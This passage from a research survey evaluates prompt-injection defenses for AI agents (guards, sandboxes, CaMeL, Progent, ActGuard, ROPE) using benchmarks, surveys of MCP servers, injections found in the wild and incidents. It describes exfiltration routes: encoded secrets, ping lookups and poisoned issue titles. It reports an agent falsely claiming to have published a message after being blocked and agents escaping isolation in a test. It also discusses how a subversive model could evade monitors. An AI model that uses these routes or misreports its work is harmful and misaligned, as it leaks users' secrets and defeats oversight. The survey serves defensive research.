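Singh and Srinivasa wrote 11 tasks for a first cohort and 30 for a second. They ran each task twice under each of five configurations, which made 110 runs in the first cohort and 300 in the second. Each run had a new fake secret. An attack counted as harmful if the secret reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the unapproved server at all, or if a protected file changed. They checked this in the servers' records and the files themselves, because a guard's log shows what the guard decided, not what reached the servers.

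| Configuration | Harmful attacks, first cohort | Legitimate tasks completed, first cohort | Harmful attacks, second cohort | Legitimate tasks completed, second cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and forwarding | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
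| The same, with a check on contents | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

With the sandbox alone, no attack did harm, but every legitimate task that needed the network failed. Forwarding requests restored all the uploads but also let secrets out. The guard could have inspected the contents of each request, but its rule checked only the destination. The sandbox couldn't stop the leaks because forwarded requests never went through it.

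The last configuration refuses any upload that contains a complete line from a sensitive file. Both remaining leaks came from one task, in which the agent sent the secret value without the variable name that precedes it in the file. In a separate study of 72 runs, encoded secrets also got past the check. Encoding hid three leaks from the researchers' own detector as well. Two of these leaks were in runs that used only the guard and had at first looked like successful defenses.

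A much stricter rule blocked all uploads and shell commands once the agent had read a sensitive file. It stopped the leaks, but it also blocked every legitimate upload the agent attempted afterward.

Another approach is to specify exactly what the agent may send. Singh and Srinivasa tested a rule that accepted only four exact versions of a fixed public message. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. After each of the four refusals, the agent still reported that it had published the message. When the researchers changed the rule to accept different forms of line break, both legitimate uploads succeeded and both attacks still failed. A rule like this suits a message that someone can write down in advance, but not a free-text report, since nobody can list every acceptable report.

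The forwarding problem also appeared with a more elaborate guard. In 80 more runs, Singh and Srinivasa used SafeAgents, which combines a scanner with a model-based judge, and OpenShell as the sandbox. Forwarding restored the legitimate uploads, but it also delivered the entire settings file in both runs of an encoded attack. The judge never assessed those requests because it receives only calls the scanner has flagged. In 12 other runs, the judge gave no usable verdict, apparently because it ran out of output tokens, and the researchers did not score them. The forwarding service was their own, so the leaks don't reveal a flaw in either product.

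These results come from one open-weight model running locally, on tasks the researchers wrote, with no adaptive attacker. Half of the attack runs in the first cohort and two thirds in the second did no harm even without a defense. Zero harmful runs out of 36 is consistent with a true rate of up to 8%, at 95% confidence. But the 36 runs covered only 18 different attacks, and counting each attack once raises that limit to about 15%. The rates are therefore a poor guide to deployed systems. However, one example is enough to establish the main finding, and the study provides several in which the system approved the right destination and sent it a secret.

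### From tool calls to shell commands

A monitor's rules are written for a particular interface. Progent's rules, for example, refer to named tools and their arguments. A coding agent often works through a shell instead, where one tool accepts commands that can do almost anything. To apply a rule, the monitor has to determine what a command will do, and the same action can be written in many ways.

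Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested two tool-level defenses, Progent and CaMeL, on an agent that can only issue shell commands, one per turn. Their benchmark has 40 tasks and 56 attacks. For Progent, they wrote code that breaks each command into the programs it runs and the places it sends or writes data, then checks these against a list of permissions derived from the user's task. For CaMeL, they kept one central idea, that the policy comes only from the user's request and later text can't change it. They enforced this policy with a gate on the commands, without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model.

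They ran five models on 200 combinations of task and attack with each defense.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, CaMeL-style gate | Attack success, adapted Progent | Utility, no defense | Utility, CaMeL-style gate | Utility, adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
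| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither defense clearly reduced attack success on any model. The CaMeL-style gate barely changed it. The adapted Progent cut utility by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with utility figures. Attack success clearly changed only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent, where it rose. That increase is hard to interpret because a spending cap cut this model's runs short in the main benchmark, which made its attack success rate look low.

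The scoring may also have been unfair to both defenses. A language model judged each run and was told to count the agent as compromised if it followed planted text even partly. If the agent adopted the attacker's goal but the gate blocked the harmful command, the judge could still count the attack as a success. The benchmark also has automatic checks for concrete effects, such as altered files, but the comparison of these two defenses uses the judge's score.

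Nguyen and colleagues caution that their conclusions apply to these adaptations and not to every version of Progent or CaMeL. This caveat is especially important for CaMeL, because its guarantee depends on the interpreter they left out. Their results are more relevant to teams that adapt a published defense to their own agents. These teams can't assume that the original guarantee still holds and have to establish it again for the new interface.

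Operating system checks depend less on which interface the agent uses. In Singh and Srinivasa's 72-run study, an agent could get past the guard by using another name for a protected file, because the guard checked the name in the call. The sandbox prevented the change because it protected the file itself. That protection applies whether the agent uses a file tool, a shell or a script. But an operating system can't tell a genuine payment from a forged one, so its checks can't replace a rule about payees.

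Attack results don't carry over reliably between interfaces either. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded through the shell and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which offer structured tools. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because they repeated only attacks that had worked once.

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, was the only added defense that clearly helped in INFUSE. Compared with the models they were built on, its smaller version reduced attack success by 55% and its larger version by 74%. However, INFUSE used fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign had done badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search.

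### Side channels and harmful text

Information can leak even if a monitor checks every tool call. An outsider may learn something from how long an agent takes, whether it stops with an error, or how often it makes a harmless request. Narisetty and colleagues class these leaks, called side channels, as incomplete checking.

Suppose a program reads a private number and then fetches a page from the outsider's website, but stops with an error before the fetch if the number is odd. The request contains nothing private, but the outsider can tell whether the number is odd from whether the request arrives. Each such task reveals one bit, and a six-digit code holds about 20 bits, so 20 tasks could reveal the whole code.

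Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system. One used an error that the attacker triggers, and the other used an indirect dependency on private data, a form of implicit flow. The designers also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates. Closing such channels completely would require the agent's visible behavior to be the same whatever the private data contained. The extra machinery would make the monitor larger and harder to verify, which conflicts with Anderson's third condition.

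Text can also do harm without any forbidden action. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a bill in which an attacker has planted a false notice that the supplier has changed banks. The summary repeats the notice, and the user pays the wrong account by hand. The agent has only read a file and answered a question, so a monitor on its tool calls has nothing to block. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm. Narisetty and colleagues expect it to matter more as people act on more text from agents.

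A monitor could treat the agent's answer as an action, as Choi and colleagues did when they extended CaMeL's policies to cover it. But refusing every answer based on untrusted text would stop the agent from summarizing most email and web pages. Marking doubtful claims would keep the agent useful, though the user would still have to decide which to believe.

### Deceived models and models that act against their overseers

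Most defense papers assume that the model works for its user until planted text deceives it. Singh and Srinivasa, for example, state that their results don't cover a model that deliberately subverts its controls. A separate field, AI control, studies what monitoring can achieve against such a model.

The distinction matters most where a defense trusts a model. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from its planner, but this doesn't help if the planner would write a harmful program on its own. FIDES also trusts its models. A model that writes Progent's policies could deliberately make them too permissive.

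A fixed payment rule depends less on the model's motives, since it blocks payments to a forbidden account whatever the model's reason for making them. But a model acting against its overseers could search for unchecked routes over many tasks, without waiting for an outsider's text to reach it. It could also choose harmful actions that the rules allow, or alter the settings and logs that people rely on to supervise it. Anderson's three conditions fit this case better than most agent threat models do, because they assume that the program under control may be hostile.

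## Whether test tasks resemble real work

The measured cost of a defense depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Suppose a defense makes the agent write its whole plan before it reads any outside data, and then forbids changes. The agent will fail every task whose later steps depend on what it finds along the way. If a share d of the tasks are like that, its utility U is limited to

U ≤ 1 − d

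*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so freezing the plan rules out about 6% of the benchmark. Paying the bill isn't one of the six, because the request already reveals both steps. A frozen plan also stops any attack that needs a tool call outside it. On AgentDojo, a defense can therefore look safe and useful just by holding the agent to its first plan.

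The outside data in AgentDojo rarely contains helpful instructions, so ignoring every instruction in it appears to do little harm. In ordinary use, though, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and an agent that ignores this can't buy anything.

### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues published AgentDyn in February 2026 and revised it in May. It has 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals in three environments (shopping, GitHub and daily life), which combine into 560 attack cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, with 33 tools available, compared with averages of 3.5 steps, 1.4 applications and about 20 tools in AgentDojo. Every AgentDyn task requires replanning and includes at least one outside instruction that the agent must follow.

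In a test task, a shop may email a one-time password during checkout, which the agent has to fetch and enter even though the user never mentioned email. GitHub may reject an upload with a message to download the latest version first. On web pages, the attacker's text appears only in advertising space, because outsiders can buy that space but usually can't change the rest of the page.

Longer tasks are harder to plan in advance. If a planner can foresee each step with probability s, independently of the others, it foresees all n steps with probability sⁿ. With s = 0.9, that is 69% for AgentDojo's average task length and 47% for AgentDyn's. In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), plans written at the start of AgentDyn tasks matched the agent's later actions only 10 to 16% of the time, depending on the model, and never matched under attack. Predictions of the next tool alone were right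 59 to 72% of the time without an attack. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for whole plans, because a 66% chance of being right at each step would give only about a 5% chance of getting all seven steps right.

Li and colleagues tested ten defenses on up to twelve models, using AgentDojo's stock attack message. The table gives results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

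| Defense | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
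| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Without a defense, GPT-4o completed about half the tasks under attack on both benchmarks, so AgentDyn's difficulty alone doesn't explain the low scores. Most of the loss comes from over-blocking, in which a defense refuses legitimate actions or removes data the agent needs. The contrast is clearest with Progent, which reduced GPT-4o's ordinary utility by about 3 percentage points in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests and by 47 on AgentDyn.

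The defenses block legitimate work for different reasons. ProtectAI and PIGuard misclassify helpful instructions as injections. PromptGuard2 discards a whole tool result when it detects an injection, so the agent also loses the information it was looking for. Tool Filter picks the tools at the start and leaves out ones that become necessary later. CaMeL's fixed program similarly leaves out steps that become necessary later, and CaMeL completed no tasks on any of the twelve models.

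Progent's ordinary utility ranged from 3% to 25% on the four models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues explain that it struggles to assign permissions across so many tools, and that the mistakes accumulate over a long task. The configuration may also have lowered its utility. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later reran the test in *Evolution Under Fire* and found that the released AgentDyn adapter for Progent turns policy updates off by default. If the original test used that default, it measured Progent without the feature designed for tasks like these. In the rerun, attacks on the model Qwen3.5-35B also succeeded more often with Progent than without it, in 510 of 560 cases compared with 180. A fault in the setup seems the most likely explanation.

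Three of AgentDyn's authors also helped design PIGuard and DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make those two look bad.

### Zero attacks and zero completed tasks

When a defended agent completes no tasks, an attack success rate of zero does not show that the defense would protect a working agent. The attacks may have failed because the agent stopped before it reached the planted text, rather than because the defense blocked them.

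Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request from its user. With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, the agent carried out all 28 goals. With CaMeL it carried out 13, so a failed attack using any of the other 15 is little evidence of security. Even for the 13, the attack counts don't show whether the agent read the injection. A more informative test would count only runs in which the agent reads the planted text and still finishes the user's task.

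CaMeL's record of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is better evidence because the agent was still doing some work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded while the agent completed 195 of the 629 attacked tasks. Without an attack, it completed 29 of 97 tasks, so the defense made the agent much less useful.

The AgentDyn result might not reflect how a carefully configured CaMeL would perform. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would need extensive policies for each environment. But better policies wouldn't let a fixed program add a step to fetch a one-time password.

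If an agent completes almost nothing, its operators would probably loosen the defense by permitting more tools, trusting more sources or switching off a check. The published attack success rate doesn't apply to the loosened system, which nobody has tested.

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of loosening a defense's rules. The strictest version they tested on AgentDyn accepted sensitive arguments, such as a payee, only from the request itself. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 18.3% of ordinary tasks, and no attacks succeeded. With a looser version that accepted any value found in the environment, the agent completed 35.0% of ordinary tasks, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. An operator who makes that change therefore can't rely on the strict version's security score.

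Smaller changes also affect results. In normal use, a model adapts ROPE's rules to each request. Over the 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened 2 rules and 0.3% of attacks succeeded, while Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67 and 5.8% succeeded. Forbidding any loosening reduced attack success to zero with all four models tested, but the three cheaper models then completed only 15 to 18% of ordinary tasks.

Loosening an agent's security policy during a task can look safe on a benchmark whose tasks can be planned in advance. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against Progent when its policy was fixed at the start, compared with 1.0% when software approved every change to the policy.

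### Comparing defenses at matched utility

Comparing two systems' attack success rates is fair when both complete the same share of ordinary tasks. In the table, Spotlighting on GPT-4o and Meta SecAlign each completed 55.0% of ordinary tasks, and their utility under attack was within about a point. Attacks succeeded 27.6% of the time against Spotlighting and 9.0% of the time against Meta SecAlign. A ranking by attack success alone would put six defenses ahead of Meta SecAlign, but none of the six completed more than 30% of ordinary tasks.

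This compares whole systems, because the underlying models differ. Meta SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. Before fine-tuning, Llama completed only 10.0% of the ordinary tasks and had an attack success rate of 11.9%. The fine-tuning evidently made the model much better at the tasks and somewhat more resistant to attacks.

When no two systems have the same utility, random refusal provides a baseline. Suppose an undefended agent has utility U₀ and attack success A₀. If it refuses a random share of its tasks, both fall in proportion, so at utility U its expected attack success is

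A₀ × U / U₀

DRIFT completed 30.0% of ordinary tasks. If GPT-4o refused tasks at random until its utility fell from 53.3% to that level, its attack success rate would fall from 37.8% to about 21% (37.8% × 30.0 / 53.3). DRIFT's attack success rate was 0.8%, so it does far more than make the agent refuse work. For Progent, the same calculation gives 4.7% and the measured rate was 1.7%, but its utility figure is based on only 4 completed tasks out of 60. Both rates are zero for CaMeL, so this comparison can't distinguish it from an agent that refuses everything.

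The result can depend on which utility figure the comparison uses. PromptGuard2 looks better than no defense on ordinary tasks, but it completed only 20.8% of tasks under attack. Randomly refusing tasks until utility fell to that level would allow about 14% of attacks, compared with the 27.2% that PromptGuard2 allowed. A comparison should therefore report utility both with and without an attack.

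### Later defenses on AgentDyn

Several defense designers have since tested their systems on AgentDyn and got better results than most of the original ten. The table gives figures for GPT-4o-mini, including reruns by Wang, Liu and colleagues, who also developed the last system listed.

| System | Tested by | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 45.0% | 36.1% | 50.4% |
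| User's request repeated | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 41.7% | 37.7% | 31.6% |
| ROPE | Its designers | 36.7% | 29.4% | 0.3% |
| ROPE, GPT-5 sets the rules | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 30.0% | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| ActGuard | Its designers | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% |
| ActGuard, weaker verifier | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 40.0% | 24.6% | 1.8% |
| Evolved harness | Wang, Liu and colleagues | 46.7% | 39.1% | 3.0% |

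ActGuard checks each action before the agent takes it, rather than holding the agent to a plan. It looks for passages in earlier tool results that may have prompted the action, and a second model, the verifier, judges whether they contain an injection. If they do, ActGuard removes those passages and the agent tries again. This preserves much more of the agent's work than discarding whole tool results. The weaker verifier explains most of the gap between the two ActGuard rows, since ActGuard's original tests with that verifier produced similar figures.

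ROPE and ActGuard handle the bill example in opposite ways. One AgentDyn task asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee appears only in the bill, so ROPE refuses the payment even though the bill is genuine. Ma, Xiao and colleagues counted 411 ordinary runs across both benchmarks and all the models they tested. In 83 of them, the task failed after ROPE refused a legitimate value because it came only from text an attacker could have written.

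ActGuard's instructions to its verifier, by contrast, give payment details in a bill as an example of what isn't an injection. That lets the agent pay genuine bills, but a forged account number in a bill would probably pass too. AgentDyn's stock attack wouldn't reveal this weakness, because it gives the agent an explicit extra task. ActGuard's higher utility may therefore come partly from accepting a risk that the benchmark doesn't test.

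A language model produced the evolved harness by repeatedly rewriting the software around the agent. Wang, Liu and colleagues built only on versions that kept at least 80% of the original agent's successes on each utility measure, so the search could not gain security by refusing everything. But they guided the search with AgentDyn's own tasks and attacks, so the 3.0% is not a result on unseen cases. When they moved the harness unchanged to Qwen3.5-35B, 5 of the 560 benchmark attacks succeeded, compared with 15 of 82 attacks developed against earlier versions of the harness. The search had also used those 82 attacks, so even the higher rate may understate what a new attacker could achieve.

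### How far AgentDyn itself resembles real work

AgentDyn has only 20 user tasks per environment, so one task changes an environment's ordinary utility by 5 percentage points. The benchmark can clearly distinguish a defense that completes half the tasks from one that completes none, but not two defenses whose scores differ by a few points.

Its attacks are also weak against newer models. With no defense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of ordinary tasks, and the stock attack succeeded 0.9% of the time. DRIFT lowered attack success to 0.2% but utility to 28.3%. On these figures alone, an operator would do best to run the model without DRIFT. Attacks that Li and colleagues adapted by hand succeeded only slightly more often, at 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% on GPT-5.1. They acknowledge this weakness and say their main aim was to measure utility. The low rates don't show how the undefended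 model would fare against a stronger attacker.

A careful assistant might question some of the benchmark's helpful instructions. In one email, a friend asks the user to buy a light bulb through the friend's account and supplies the password. Another email recommends a coupon site that asks for the email address on the user's shopping account. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask scored poorly. Some of what the test counts as over-blocking could therefore be reasonable caution, especially in a product where the user can answer questions.

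About 6% of AgentDojo's tasks require replanning, while all of AgentDyn's do. Both figures are extremes, and neither comes from a survey of what people ask agents to do. Neither benchmark covers everything that matters in long-term use, either. Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions.

Many deployed agents do narrow jobs. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), a developer can write the security policy for a conventional app in advance because the app usually has a single purpose, whereas a general agent's permissions depend on each new task. An agent that only pays invoices from registered suppliers is closer to the conventional app. Its steps rarely change, and a frozen plan might limit it very little. An operator could estimate d for such an agent by counting how many past tasks needed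 a step that couldn't be predicted from the request.

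## How often the assumptions hold in deployed products

Nobody has measured how often the six assumptions hold across the agents that people use. Researchers have surveyed the default settings of agent software, counted injected text in real documents and demonstrated attacks on products. Companies and journalists have traced a few harmful incidents to their causes. Only the surveys and counts produce rates, and those rates have different denominators.

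### Default settings

The best evidence concerns complete checking. Many designs rely on a person to approve dangerous actions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require any software to ask for confirmation. Both the server that provides the tool and the host application that runs the agent can ask. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined the source code of servers and hosts.

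Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval 82 to 95%). A tool counts as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. For nearly all the remaining destructive tools, the model can confirm the action itself by setting an argument. Among 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default. They also paired the destructive tools in their sample with the 25 hosts that are finished applications. In 60.7% of pairs, the action would run without enforced human approval.

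MCP servers and hosts often rely on each other to ask the user for confirmation before a destructive action. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server requests confirmation before deleting a database, but deletes it anyway if the host can't relay the request. By default, the coding agent Cline and three other hosts neither relay such requests nor ask for confirmation themselves, so their users would not be asked.

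Operators can switch approval on, and closed-source products may be stricter. Including seven closed-source products, among them Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure from 60.7% to 47.5%. Both figures count every pair equally, regardless of how many people use the software, so neither is the share of real deletions that happen without approval.

Hosts could close most of the gap by asking for approval of every tool that its developer hasn't marked as read-only or non-destructive, which would cut the unapproved share to 5.4%. But hosts would then also ask in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%, for tools that Yao and colleagues' software had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. Users who see many needless prompts may stop reading them.

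Server logins are part of the trusted base too. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers on the internet offered their tools to anyone who connected. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports an authentication weakness on 380 of 414 servers, or 92%. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. The 92% matches the share of servers without OAuth, a standard login protocol, so a server protected by a fixed key may have counted as weak. By that rule, about 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study would count as weak.

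Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records. They also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test, out of an initial 2,428. Strict company access controls kept them out of 316 others, so the best-protected servers were the least likely to be tested.

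Tool descriptions are often wrong without anyone intending harm. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93% did not match. Most of the mismatches were claims about features that the code lacks, which are more likely to cause a failed task than a theft. Other descriptions omitted something the code does, such as sending data to an outside server. A policy that relies on such a description would treat the tool as safer than it is.

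### Injected text in the wild

The most careful count of injected text comes from job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ for text that software can read but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. In the longer-running of their two datasets, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

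Zhang and colleagues call 1% a conservative lower bound, but the evidence for this is weak. Their own check found that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms. They also read 100 résumés that neither detection method had flagged and found no hidden text. If 3% of such résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still include none about 5% of the time. The true rate could therefore be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

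More than 90% of the passages hidden in the résumés gave no instructions. Applicants listed extra skills or invented experience, and some did this in 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés. General-purpose injection detectors did badly because they look mainly for instructions. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, PromptArmor caught 7 and PromptGuard caught 5. Data Sentinel caught 87, but only because it flagged nearly every résumé. The assumption of fixed attacks failed here even though the attackers were ordinary job seekers with no way to study the defense.

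The study counts attempts, whose success depends partly on how common they are. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single injected résumé reliably rose in the ranking among similar candidates. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the screener, the success rate approached zero once about 80% of the candidates' résumés contained injections. A success rate measured with one attacker can't be assumed to hold in a market with many.

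Injected instructions are much rarer on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Website operators had written 81% of these. In a somewhat larger collection, many injections tried to identify AI visitors or protect content from them. In tests on 13 models, at most 8% of attempts worked when a model received the page as plain text, and about 1% or less worked when it also received the page's structure.

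Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A forged account number or a hidden list of skills contains none of these phrases, so the search would miss the kind of text that dominates in résumés.

Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few injections aimed at stealing data looked like experiments. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, and its data source excludes most social media. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security) notes that the security firm Forcepoint published further cases the same week. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for attacking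 agents this way.

### Malicious add-ons

Organized criminals have already attacked agents through their add-ons. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can install packages called skills from a marketplace, ClawHub. In early 2026, a campaign called ClawHavoc used ClawHub to spread software that steals passwords and keys. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts. The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings, so the metadata people used to choose a skill was false. They needed only an account more than a week old to publish.

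Estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that were malicious vary by source and date. *ASTELD* (2026) gives 341 of 2,857 skills in the first audit, or 12%, and at least 824 of about 10,700 in a later one, or 8%. *SkillGate* (2026) gives 1,184 as roughly 20% of listed skills, which implies a total of about 5,900 and doesn't fit the later audit. *Technical Report* (2026) confirms only 76 by hand, but its reviewers ran out of time to check everything their scanner had flagged. It also counts copies of the same skill separately.

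A few busy groups can dominate such counts. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 86.3% of 703 malicious skills used the same trick, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent must install first. A scanner that recognized this trick would score well on the collection but might miss most other attacks. The number of listings also doesn't show how many people installed the skills. A study would need to use installations as its denominator to measure that.

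### Demonstrations on real products

A demonstrated attack proves that an assumption can fail in a product. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes eleven attacks on products including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and marks which of five security principles each one broke. Every attack broke at least two. All eleven let information flow where it shouldn't have, and six exploited an agent that had more permission than it needed.

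One of the attacks was on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers. It didn't ask before running ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds. Ping first looks up the other computer's address, and that lookup can carry data out, so a planted instruction could use ping to leak keys from a settings file. The approval step worked as designed, but the list of harmless commands wrongly included ping.

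Researchers rarely publish attacks that don't work, so we can't infer a failure rate from eleven successes out of eleven. Constantin describes four teams that broke agents within ten days in July 2026, but nobody knows how many other teams tried and gave up. Researchers have also published almost no tests of some products. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies on the security of agents that search the web and write reports, and found none that tested poisoned sources from start to finish on a commercial product.

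### Incidents with a known cause

The best-documented incident happened at Cline. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company set up Claude in December 2025 to sort incoming reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run shell commands while handling it. The sorting job had few permissions, but it shared a file cache with the nightly job that publishes new versions of Cline. An outsider could use an instruction in a report's title to tamper with the cache and reach the publishing credentials.

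Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't address it until Khan made it public on February 9, and then removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes. While replacing the credentials, staff deleted the wrong token. The page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, although the exposed token still worked. On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw.

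That version stayed available for eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. The attack put unwanted software on other people's machines, but the same access could have been used to install something much more harmful.

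In other incidents, nobody attacked the agent, so an attack success rate doesn't cover them. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine review. It collected the computer's stored variables instead and leaked live passwords. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions a more serious case, in which OpenAI was testing agents with reduced model safeguards. The agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

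| Case | Evidence | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden skills in résumés | Observed in the wild | Fixed attacks: detectors looked for instructions |
| ChatGPT saves a stranger's text as a memory | Demonstration | Correct labels: the app treated the text as the user's own |
| ClawHavoc skills | Observed in the wild | Intact metadata: names and ratings misled users |
| Claude Code leaks data through ping | Demonstration | Right policy: the list of harmless commands was wrong |
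| Passwords leaked after a missing file | Incident | Right policy: the assistant could read secrets it didn't need |
| Cline's unauthorized release | Incident | Right policy and complete checking: strangers' text reached a shell, and a shared cache bypassed the job's limits |
| Agents escape an OpenAI test | Incident | Complete checking: shared infrastructure offered a way around the isolation |
| Open server with customer records | Configuration survey | Complete checking: the server had no login |

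The table has no case for the assumption of representative tasks. A defense that blocks too much work leads to complaints or gets switched off, and neither shows up in an incident database.

Incident counts are probably far too low. A payment to a forged account looks like any other payment in the agent's records, and the victim may blame the supplier. Companies also have little reason to announce a failure that outsiders haven't noticed, and even an outsider's report can go unaddressed, as Khan's did at Cline for 39 days.

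### What developers say and what they ship

Developers are fairly open about the limits of their products. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

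OpenAI responded by retraining the model and strengthening the safeguards around it. It also advises users to stay logged out when a task doesn't need their accounts, to read confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad requests. The last piece of advice fits Ma and colleagues' finding that vague requests are easier to exploit, but it also makes the product's security depend partly on how people phrase their requests. Google similarly says of its office software that injection isn't a problem a company can solve once and then stop working on (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Anthropic's system cards report attack success rates for particular tests and offer no guarantee.

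The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, advises against relying on detection alone and recommends fixed limits outside the model. It warns that some of these limits depend on "implementation discipline" as well as on the protocol. It also says that approval prompts may create only an illusion of oversight if people click through them, and that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks.

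The brief describes CaMeL as a design pattern with deterministic guarantees but names no product that runs it. Among the designs with proofs, FIDES has the clearest link to production, because Narisetty and colleagues describe a deployed version of it. That version trusts unlabelled data by default.

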